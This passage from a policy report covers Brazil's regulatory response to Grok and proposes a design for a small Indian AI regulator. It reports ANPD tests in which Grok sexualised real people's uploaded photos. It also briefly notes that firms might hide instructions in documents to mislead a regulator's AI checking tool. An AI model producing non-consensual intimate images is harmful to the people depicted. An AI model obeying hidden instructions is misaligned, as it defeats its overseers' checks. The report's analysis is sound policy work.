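Brazil took its first formal step 18 days after India did. By then the agency in charge, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), which enforces Brazil's data protection law, had tested Grok itself. A technical note by ANPD (2026) describes tests between 9 and 16 January on free versions of Grok, using pictures of an ANPD staff member. When the testers asked for a nude image of a particular person without supplying a photograph, Grok blurred the result and blocked the download. When they uploaded a real photograph, it changed the person's clothes and put them in an intimate, sexualised setting. The testers did not use any images of children.

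These tests needed no access to the model's code and no cooperation from the company. They were also more informative than the company's own paperwork, because a risk assessment can go out of date as soon as the developer adds a feature. In an earlier inquiry into how X used personal data to train Grok, X told ANPD that its security team rated the general security risks as minimal. The safeguards X described covered only text, because Grok had fewer functions at the time.

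ANPD reasoned that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one counts as processing that person's data. Grok had no legal basis for doing this, and people had not posted their photographs for that purpose. The argument protects women who have never used X. It also avoids the question of whether Grok or the user was the author, because the law applies to whoever processes the data. India's Data Protection Board could not have tried the same approach because it cannot investigate breaches until 2027.

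On 20 January MPF, Senacon and ANPD issued a joint recommendation. MPF is the federal prosecution service and Senacon is the justice ministry's consumer secretariat. They told X's Brazilian subsidiary, X Brasil, to do five things:

- Immediately stop Grok from making sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent, in every version of the product.
- Set up a procedure within 30 days to find and delete the material already on X.
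- Enforce X's own rules against such content, and report every month on the accounts it suspended.
- Give victims an effective way to complain.
- Write a data protection impact report that sets out the risks before and after safeguards.

X Brasil had a week to reply, but the document was only a recommendation. The consumer group Idec said the agencies' approach was "like sending a polite letter to a forest fire" and wanted a suspension instead.

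### The subsidiary that could not intervene

According to Dias, X Brasil first responded that the @Grok account was like any other user's account on X. On 27 January it added that xAI operated the account and that X Brasil had no "technical or legal means" to intervene in the platform.

In the same letter, X Brasil reported that the company had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. Even if all those posts contained sexualised images, they would amount to less than 0.2% of the campaign group's 3 million. It also said that "comprehensive technical solutions" had stopped Grok from making non-consensual images of real people worldwide since 20 January. Grok's account had apologised on 31 December, so the company knew of the problem almost three weeks before the fix.

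The 20 January fix was far from complete. Six Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, and Dias reports that it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. She does not separate the two rounds, so the figure combines results from before and after the fix. However, the Brazilian agencies also found in their own preliminary tests that the failures had continued.

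On 11 February ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop the images immediately and to prove within five business days that its measures worked. The prosecutors demanded monthly figures on removals and suspensions. The agencies threatened fines and court action, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). It is unclear whether X supplied the proof.

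In August 2026, X Brasil submitted a compliance plan to Brazil's electoral court ahead of the October elections. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) repeats that the company has no technical or legal means to intervene in X or Grok, but it also describes 12 risks to the election and the measures against them, including Grok's filters. So the subsidiary could get detailed information from the foreign companies when a Brazilian court required it. The plan rates the risk from synthetic media such as deepfakes as high before safeguards and low after them, but these ratings are the companies' own, like the "minimal" risk that X had earlier reported to ANPD.

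### The institutions behind Brazil's response

The agencies could answer the subsidiary's argument with Brazilian law. The 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, applies to a foreign company that offers services to Brazilians or has a related company in Brazil. Dias reports that courts have long refused to treat companies in the same corporate group as unrelated. In 2024 Musk defied an order to suspend X accounts linked to an attempted coup. The Supreme Court then suspended X throughout Brazil and made Starlink, his satellite internet company, pay X's fines from its Brazilian bank accounts.

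The agencies also relied on a Supreme Court ruling from 2025. Under Article 19 of the internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove it. The court held that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to important rights. Platforms now have a duty of care to prevent especially serious crimes from spreading on a large scale, including crimes against children and crimes against women because of their sex. A platform that systematically fails in that duty can be liable without a court order or even a notice.

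Under the ruling, the agencies no longer had to list illegal images one at a time and could instead ask X to show that it had no systemic failure. X objected that the ruling was still open to appeal. The agencies had a second argument, that X could not claim an immunity meant for other people's content because Grok had helped to create the images. Yasmin Curzi, a legal scholar whom Dias interviewed, thought the agencies did not need the ruling, because Brazilian law already made platforms liable if they failed to remove intimate images promptly after a notice.

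None of these laws required anyone to test Grok before its release. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, might have helped. It sorts AI systems by risk and would ban those that facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material. Curzi wants image generators to go through a supervised trial before they reach the market. The bill was before the lower house of Congress in February and had not passed by July. In a case like this, it would mainly help catch the problem earlier, since a test as simple as ANPD's could have exposed it before Grok made millions of images.

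ANPD has meanwhile become a more powerful regulator. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it from an "authority" into a regulatory agency, and Congress made the change permanent in February 2026, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*. In August the agency suspended livestreams on the chat platform Discord and then turned to other platforms and AI tools (Panho, 2026, *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*). On 25 August ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against TikTok for failing to protect children's data. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also agreed to a plan to correct the violations.

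Brazil did not get a quick fix for Grok, but its regulator, ANPD, ended the year better prepared for the next case, and X would have more reason to fear it now than in January. The agency has also begun monitoring whether AI providers follow a 2026 decree on protecting women online, which covers intimate images shared without consent. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that in November ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were jointly checking AI platforms' safeguards against child abuse images.

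Although Kenya and Nigeria have fewer of these institutions, Schwab and colleagues found that both were drafting some of the most demanding duties for model providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Such duties would give officials clearer grounds for action than Brazil's had. But X disputed its responsibility for weeks even though Brazil had prosecutors, a consumer authority, an agency able to test the product and a court that had already shut X down once. A small regulator in Nairobi or Abuja could copy ANPD's tests in a few days but would find it much harder to keep up the dispute afterwards. A strict law that it could not enforce would be another case of premature imitation.

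### Whose pressure worked?

The timing does not establish that Indonesia's block led to X's worldwide fix. X dated the fix to ten days after the block, 18 days after India's letter and the same day as Brazil's recommendation. By then, ANPD noted, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X, and Italy's data protection authority had warned that such images could break European law. The European Union also opened an investigation. Britain and France were still pressing the company in February, according to TRT World. X could have been responding to any of these governments, to bad publicity or to its advertisers.

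If X changed Grok to satisfy Britain or the EU, the Brussels effect may have protected women in Indonesia too. But X had earlier said it was blocking such images only where they were illegal. Under that policy, a country's own law could affect what Grok would do there, even if the country's regulator never wrote to X.

Speed is hard to compare because the three governments obtained different things. India got an admission after nine days, and Indonesia got a written promise after three weeks. Brazil got a list of removals after one week but rejected it as unproven. Brazil looks slowest partly because ANPD ran tests and published them. If Indian or Indonesian officials had done the same, their cases might have looked unfinished too.

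*Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reports that an investigation in June 2026 found people were still using Grok to make and host fake pornographic images of celebrities and politicians. On 23 November, the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under their consumer protection laws. *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (C-Level Folha, 2026) notes that Grok's image tool had launched with a "spicy mode" for sexualised content. The company says that users who made images of minors or of people who had not consented broke its terms of service.

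### What each kind of pressure achieved and cost

Indonesia's block is the clearest case of a demand that X could not wait out. X had no access to Indonesian users for as long as it delayed, whereas it lost very little by prolonging its correspondence with Brazil. But the block also cut off everyone who used Grok to translate a letter or study for an exam. It is poorly suited to supervision too, because the ministry would have to cut everyone off again to punish a small lapse.

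Brazil's action against Discord suggests a middle course. ANPD suspended one function, livestreaming, and left the rest of the service running. The equivalent for Grok would have been to suspend image editing until the company passed a test. A regulator usually needs the company's cooperation to do this, since an internet provider can rarely block a single function inside an app. The threat of a full block may make a company cooperate.

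India saved time because MeitY could write to X on its own, while Brazil's three agencies had to agree on a text. The joint text was stronger, though, because a company that defeated the data protection argument would still have to answer under consumer law. India's approach also lets one ministry alone decide what is objectionable. MeitY demanded action on "obscene, nude, indecent and explicit content", according to The News Minute's *Union govt warns X of legal action over obscene content*. Those words could cover a consenting adult's picture or a work of art, and MeitY threatened both users and the company with legal consequences "without any further notice".

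Brazil's agencies defined the harm much more narrowly, as sexualised images of children or of identifiable adults who had not consented. They still recommended a harsh remedy, asking X to permanently suspend every account involved in making such images and to report the suspensions each month. A company that has to show results to a regulator has good reason to suspend accounts in doubtful cases too, and the agencies did not ask X to report how many suspensions were mistaken.

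A local office gave India and Brazil someone to write to, but not control over the model. The office was useful mainly because Brazilian law let officials pursue the whole corporate group. As a result, any business that X or its sister companies have in Brazil is exposed to the group's disputes. In the 2024 dispute over X, money from Starlink's business paid the fines, although Starlink's customers had no part in the dispute.

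Publishing its reasons slowed Brazil's response but made the company's answers easier to challenge. The government posted X Brasil's first letter online even though the company had marked it confidential. Journalists could then compare the company's claim of "rapid measures" with its later letter, which gave 20 January as the date of the full fix. In India, unnamed officials supplied a few figures, which were not enough for anyone outside the government to make that kind of comparison.

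## Designing an AI regulator with few staff

Brazil's data protection agency tested Grok with free accounts and pictures of one staff member. Supervising every large organisation that uses AI would take far more work, so a regulator's staff size limits what the law it enforces can sensibly require.

### A staffing budget

Suppose India creates an AI regulator with 40 technical officers who each work 200 days a year, for a total of 8,000 days. All figures in this example are invented. Reviewing ten model providers at 200 days each takes 2,000 days, and inspecting 400 large deployers at 15 days each takes the other 6,000. That leaves no time to read accident reports or prepare for court.

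If 30% of the posts are vacant, 28 officers remain and the budget shrinks to 5,600 days. A 30% vacancy rate is fairly optimistic for India, where the competition regulator has 42% of its posts vacant and CDSCO lacked more than half its inspectors in late 2024.

The regulator is now 2,400 days short. Even if it dropped the provider reviews, it would not have enough time to inspect every deployer. If it kept them, it could inspect only 240 deployers a year. Cutting each inspection to nine days would let it inspect all 400, but hurried inspectors would probably check only the paperwork.

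A better plan would drop full technical reviews of frontier models, since developers and foreign institutes already test them. Officers could spend 50 days per provider reading their test reports and testing what those leave out, such as performance in Indian languages. They could then inspect a sample of 200 deployers and leave the other 200 to private auditors.

| Task | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
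| Read foreign reports and fill the gaps | 10 providers × 50 days | 500 |
| Inspect the deployers that look riskiest | 120 × 15 days | 1,800 |
| Inspect deployers chosen at random | 80 × 15 days | 1,200 |
| Repeat part of the private auditors' work | 40 audits × 5 days | 200 |
| Read incident reports | 600 × 1 day | 600 |
| Investigate the worst incidents | 20 × 40 days | 800 |
| Write decisions, defend appeals and review rules | Fixed allowance | 500 |
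| Total | | 5,600 |

This plan depends on foreign testers who have no obligation to India. In October the IT minister urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, EconoTimes reported. Such an agreement would make foreign reports easier to use. The plan also leaves no spare capacity, so each further vacancy would mean about 13 fewer inspections.

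### Duties that a small staff can check

The regulator should begin with a few bright-line duties. An official can quickly establish whether a hospital has registered its AI system, told patients about it and kept the required records. In the working-paper version of *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) suggest that a ban on Sunday liquor sales may be easier to enforce than a Sunday liquor tax, especially if private citizens can report breaches. Patients can similarly help by reporting a missing AI notice, though they can't spot a careless choice of model.

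Companies may meet such duties on paper and change nothing else, as the Surat factories did when they installed pollution equipment and left it off. A badly chosen rule can also do harm. The Pioneer's *Sovereign Confusion*, an opinion piece by a physicist, argues that nobody can reliably verify a complex deepfake within India's three-hour removal deadline, so platforms will use automatic filters that remove too much. The first duties should therefore be ones that a company can perform well in the time allowed and that leave evidence for an inspector. For example, nobody can find out whether a bank's model is fair without the rejected loan applications, although keeping them does not make the model fair. The regulator can add a broad duty of fairness once it has seen enough cases to explain what that duty means.

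Most of these duties should fall on a short list of large firms. Otherwise, a weak regulator can end up pursuing small ones, as Glaeser and Shleifer describe in Russia. An anti-monopoly commission set up there in 1992 could not stand up to large enterprises, so it compiled lists of small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off them. If Parliament defined the list by the number of people a company's AI affects, it would be harder for officials to pick easy targets. Such a list would also spare startups, which, according to the Pioneer article, would suffer most from a law that regulators lack the skill to enforce.

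But small companies can do terrible harm. Sresan, which made the poisonous Coldrif syrup, had about 15 workers. A short list would work better if small deployers in dangerous fields such as diagnosis still had to register and report accidents, and if the regulator could inspect them after an accident. With few inspectors, the regulator would still miss some of them until someone got hurt. Companies might also split up to stay off the list, so the threshold should count firms with the same owner together.

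Deployers usually learn of a failure before any official does, so they should have to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline. MeitY's guidelines propose an incident database but, according to a summary on Mondaq, create no new penalties or offences. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras has proposed a reporting framework with an authority to run the database. A workable rule might require a short notice within 72 hours, giving the model version and the number of people affected, and a full report within 30 days. Companies that missed a deadline would pay an automatic fine, but reporting an incident would not itself bring a penalty.

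A company could avoid the fine for reporting an accident late by hiding the accident completely. To detect this, officials would have to compare reports with patients' complaints, ombudsman cases and the news. The penalty for concealment would also have to be much higher than the fine for lateness. Companies could also send too many trivial reports. If each report took a day to handle, 6,000 would take more time than the whole staff has, so companies should have to report only a few specific events, such as a death or a wrong decision about more than 100 people.

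### Inspectors and auditors

In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund helped to cut false reports of compliance by 80%. In the staffing budget, auditors would cover 200 deployers a year. If each audit cost ₹500,000, another invented figure, a similar fund would need ₹100 million a year. A levy of ₹250,000 on each of the 400 deployers would raise that amount. Every company would pay the levy whether or not it was audited that year, so none could bargain with its auditor over the fee.

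India may not have enough people who can audit AI systems, and audits can become a formality. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found New York City's bias audits got companies to follow a procedure but left fixing the problems to others. The regulator could start with banks, where auditors can measure something definite, such as a loan model's error rate on a fixed set of applications. It would receive each report directly from the auditor and set a deadline for correcting any error rate above the limit.

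The regulator should combine random and targeted visits in its own inspections. It could draw 80 of the 400 deployers by lot, then let officials choose 120 of the rest. The Gujarat results support targeting, at least for a regulator with good records, so a manager might reasonably object that the random visits waste 1,200 days on companies that mostly obey the law.

But only the random visits can show how common breaches are. If inspectors found serious breaches at 16 of the 80 companies, the true share among all 400 would probably be between 12% and 28%. The lottery also limits corruption, because an official who takes a bribe to leave a company off the target list cannot promise to keep it out of a public draw. Each company would have a 20% chance of selection each year, and about a 67% chance of being selected at least once in five years. As the regulator's records improved, it could move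 some inspection days from random to targeted visits.

### Making decisions last

Publishing inspection findings costs little and makes it harder for companies to evade penalties quietly. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which compares policies on paper and does not measure their results. Companies will object that a mistaken finding can ruin them before they have answered it. The regulator could give them 14 days to reply, publish the reply beside the finding, and withhold details of any security flaw until the company has fixed it.

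Publishing information about AI systems does little by itself for the people they harm. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. The researchers warn that public registers of AI systems may win people's trust before anyone can challenge a decision.

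Decisions therefore need written reasons and a quick appeal to specialists, open to affected people as well as companies. Written reasons would help the regulator in court, because India's electricity tribunal often sends cases back when a commission has skipped a step or failed to establish the facts. Rich companies can also use appeals to stall, and Glaeser and Shleifer count delay among the ways powerful firms defeat the law. A 90-day limit on appeals would help, as would keeping the regulator's order in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. A wrong order could still bankrupt a small firm in 90 days, so the tribunal should decide requests for suspension within a week. India could add technical members to its telecom tribunal, which is already responsible for data protection appeals, instead of creating another body with vacancies to fill.

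The regulator's powers should come from an act of Parliament. Of the 31 AI-specific bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a bill. A ministry can also quickly withdraw powers that it granted by letter. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, complains that a single ministry has made most of India's AI rules without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easy both to issue and to reverse. In the United States, for example, a 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both duties, according to Gaikwad and colleagues.

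Parliament is slow and can be careless, as it was when it passed section 66A in two days. In July, the IT secretary said that his officials could draft an AI law but that he could not comment on when it would come out, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). A short act could set out the powers, penalties and rights, and let the regulator change thresholds and technical details after a public consultation, without returning to Parliament every time the technology changes.

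Those detailed rules should have expiry dates. The evidence for this is weaker than for random auditors, because it comes from a few Indian failures rather than a trial. India's drone ban, which had no end date, lasted four years. However, companies may stall until a rule expires, and a busy regulator may let a good one lapse. Only the detailed rules should expire, and on staggered dates. With 15 rules that each last three years, officers would review five a year. At 20 days each, the reviews would take 100 of the 500 days in the last line of the budget.

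### When private lawsuits can do the work

If people harmed by AI could sue and win, companies would have a reason to take care even if nobody inspected them. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) ask when a country should rely on private lawsuits, regulators, both or neither. They wanted to explain why the United States moved from courts to regulators around 1900.

In the 2001 version of their theory, a company decides whether to pay for a precaution, and the state can choose among three systems:

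- **Regulation:** the company pays a fine if an inspector finds that it lacks the precaution, even if nobody has been hurt.
- **Negligence:** the company pays if an accident happens and it lacked the precaution.
- **Strict liability:** the company pays for every accident, however careful it was.

The company can also spend money to defeat the system, for example by intimidating officials, paying bribes or dragging out a case. It will do so whenever that costs less than the penalty.

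In a hypothetical example, checking an AI model costs a hospital group ₹1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. If the group skips the checks, an inspector has a 50% chance of finding out.

| System | Calculation | Smallest penalty that makes the checks worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | ₹1 million ÷ 0.5 | ₹2 million |
| Negligence | ₹1 million ÷ 0.10 | ₹10 million |
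| Strict liability | ₹1 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) | ₹12.5 million |

The two liability systems need larger penalties because a careless company is less likely to have an accident than to be caught by an inspector. If the hospital group could defeat any penalty for ₹5 million, it would fight a liability claim but obey the regulator, because the regulator's fine can be smaller than that. If defeating a penalty cost only ₹1.5 million, none of the systems would work, and having no rule would be best because a rule would only add bribery to the accidents. At ₹15 million, all three would work, and strict liability would be better than regulation because it does not force precautions on companies that gain nothing from them.

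The waste from ineffective checks can be large. If the checks did no good at half of all hospital groups, a serious accident would have to cause more than ₹25 million of harm for regulation to be worth its cost.

Glaeser and Shleifer support the theory mainly with history. Around 1900, the families of Americans killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% of families received nothing. In the 1990s the Czech Republic left its securities market largely to the courts, and the market collapsed amid fraud. Poland set up a strict regulator, and its market grew rapidly. The comparison doesn't prove much, because it covers only two countries and they also differed in other ways.

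Shleifer's *Efficient Regulation* attributes the spread of regulation around the world mostly to courts' failure to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general. India's record supports this view. Its courts are slow, but its drug regulator accepted letters from experts that companies had apparently written.

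### What this means for AI liability

In the theory, a company liable for an accident always faces a claim. In India, hardly any victims of AI errors would bring one. If only one accident in 20 led to a successful claim, the negligence penalty in the example would have to be 20 times as large, or ₹200 million. A hospital group would spend a great deal to avoid paying that.

In *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) examine whether India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers harm from AI. They think its definitions are broad enough for many cases, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or gives a customer false information about refunds. But the act does not cover free services, so it may exclude people who use a free chatbot. Its definition of harm for product liability also leaves out purely economic loss, so someone wrongly refused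 a loan probably could not bring a product liability claim.

Even a victim covered by the act has to prove that the AI caused the harm. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose diagnostic tool mistakes a patient's cancer for a harmless growth. The hospital, the equipment maker, the algorithm's developer and the supplier of the training images may all have contributed. The act separates manufacturers, sellers and service providers, but in AI these roles overlap. The researchers had seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts, and they suggest that low awareness and a lack of technical skill among enforcement bodies may be the reason.

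India's consumer authority has had more success with rules that apply before anyone is harmed. It has banned specific "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into choices, and has recently acted against a company over misleading advertisements and default settings. Glaeser and Shleifer recommend this kind of precaution rule for a state with middling enforcement.

Insurers could in theory supervise AI companies by charging careless ones higher premiums. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers can regulate only as far as the law makes companies liable, so weak liability in India would mean weak supervision by insurers. The government could make insurance compulsory, as countries do for nuclear plants. However, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that requiring cover on the nuclear scale, with at least €700 million in private insurance,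 could exclude countries with undeveloped insurance markets. It adds that many firms that build products on AI models are small, unlike nuclear operators, which are large enough to absorb a big loss.

Company size also matters in the theory. A company ten times larger has about ten times as much to lose from a penalty that grows with its business, but defeating the penalty does not necessarily cost ten times as much. Large frontier developers are therefore the hardest companies to control, even by regulation, and India has little leverage over them. Precaution rules suit banks and hospitals much better than they suit these developers.

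Lawsuits could still support such rules. If a deployer broke a bright-line duty and someone was then hurt, the law could presume that the breach caused the harm unless the deployer proved otherwise. An injured patient would need to show only that the hospital had skipped a required check, and would not have to understand the algorithm. MeitY's committee prefers a "graded" system in which liability depends on a company's function, the level of risk and whether it took due care. That is fairer in principle, but applying such an open standard requires judges with time and skill.

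### Proposals for an Indian AI law

Opinion in India has moved quickly towards a law. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement among officials, companies and campaigners that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a separate AI law. One activist, though, wanted immediate intervention in the government's own use of AI.

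The *India AI Governance Guidelines* make the lightest of the current proposals, which is to rely on existing laws and amend them where necessary. One amendment would clarify which AI companies count as intermediaries, a term that currently covers even cyber cafes. The guidelines cite India's limited regulatory capacity and its lack of a lead regulator for new technologies as reasons for ministries to coordinate. This approach is quick and inexpensive, but where employers and other deployers have no regulator, nobody would do the work listed in the staffing budget.

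Kumar and colleagues propose building on consumer law. They want the AI Safety Institute to train consumer forums, the bodies that hear consumers' claims, and the government's advisory groups to study gaps in the law. Training would make the existing system more useful, but it would not help people whom consumer law doesn't cover.

A third option is a single law for AI companies. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April that AIGEG, the government's coordinating group on AI, was set to call for one covering developers of large language models and chatbots. Such a law would be clearer than a patchwork of old ones. But much of it would apply to foreign companies, and India could enforce only the parts that did not require control over how those companies train their models.

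The Pioneer article would instead put responsibility for the result on the deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system to do a person's job, such as deciding on loans or choosing job applicants. This suits a small regulator because officials would not have to trace an error back through four companies. But making deployers pay for every bad result would amount to strict liability, which requires stronger courts than any other approach. The article also warns that an AI law would be a "paper tiger" without the capacity to audit.

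Pattanaik makes the most ambitious proposal, an act that would sort AI uses by risk, as the EU's does, and bind the state as well as business. He begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The system, Telangana's Samagra Vedika, removed thousands of families from the rolls. The families had to prove they were poor, but no official had to explain or check the decision. Nearly all of India's AI rules apply to platforms and private companies, so they would not have helped her.

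He is right about the state, which makes many of the decisions that would hurt poor people most if they went against them. The risk categories are more doubtful, because India would need experts to sort thousands of systems, and borrowing Europe's scheme before hiring them would be premature imitation. A regulator whose members the government appoints may also hesitate to act against a ministry. Even the United States struggles to carry out its own rules for government AI. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which fewer than 40% could be verified as carried out.

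India could place legal duties on the state before the risk categories are settled or a regulator is willing to confront it. The act could require a welfare office to tell a family that software had flagged it, have an official check the evidence, and keep supplying food until the check was done. A family or a campaign group could enforce these duties in a high court. Some ineligible families would receive rice for a few more weeks, but this would do little harm compared with wrongly cutting off thousands of poor families.

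### AI tools in place of inspectors

A regulator with 28 officers should use AI itself. Software can translate complaints, sort incident reports and compare documents far faster than people can. It could have found the identically worded letters in CDSCO's files within seconds. If an AI tool checked deployers' records in advance and cut each inspection from 15 days to 10, the 3,000 inspection days in the budget would cover 300 deployers instead of 200.

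AI could also help the regulator choose whom to inspect. Suppose 20 of the 400 deployers have a serious breach, and a tool flags 18 of them and 38 of the other 380. Inspecting all 56 would take 840 days at the usual 15 days each. Finding 18 offenders by lottery would take about 360 inspections, or 5,400 days. Even a fairly inaccurate tool could therefore save a lot of work.

The score would still be a poor basis for penalties, because about two thirds of the companies it flagged would have no serious breach. Officials in Telangana accepted the computer's answer without checking it, and a busy officer with 56 names and a deadline would be tempted to do the same. The rule requiring written reasons for every penalty would help, since a tribunal should reject a decision based only on a score.

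A tool can also check only what is in its data, and much of that would come from the companies. No program could have flagged Sresan in the national drug database, because the company never registered. Once companies worked out what the tool checked for, they would write their reports to pass, and some might hide instructions in a document to mislead it. Mistakes are harder to notice when the tool shares them with the system it is checking. If a bank's lending model and the regulator's tool were trained on similar data, both might misjudge a tailor with an irregular income, and their agreement would look like evidence that the bank's model was right.

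The regulator might rent its tool from one of the ten providers it supervises. A foreign government could also cut off access overnight, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would reduce both risks, though the model might perform less well.

No tool can replace a visit to a hospital to see whether doctors read the summaries they sign. The 80 random inspections would also show whether the regulator can trust its software. Inspectors could record the software's prediction for each company before the visit and compare it with what they find. If the software had cleared ten of the 16 companies where inspectors found serious breaches, the regulator would know that its targeted inspections had been going to the wrong companies.
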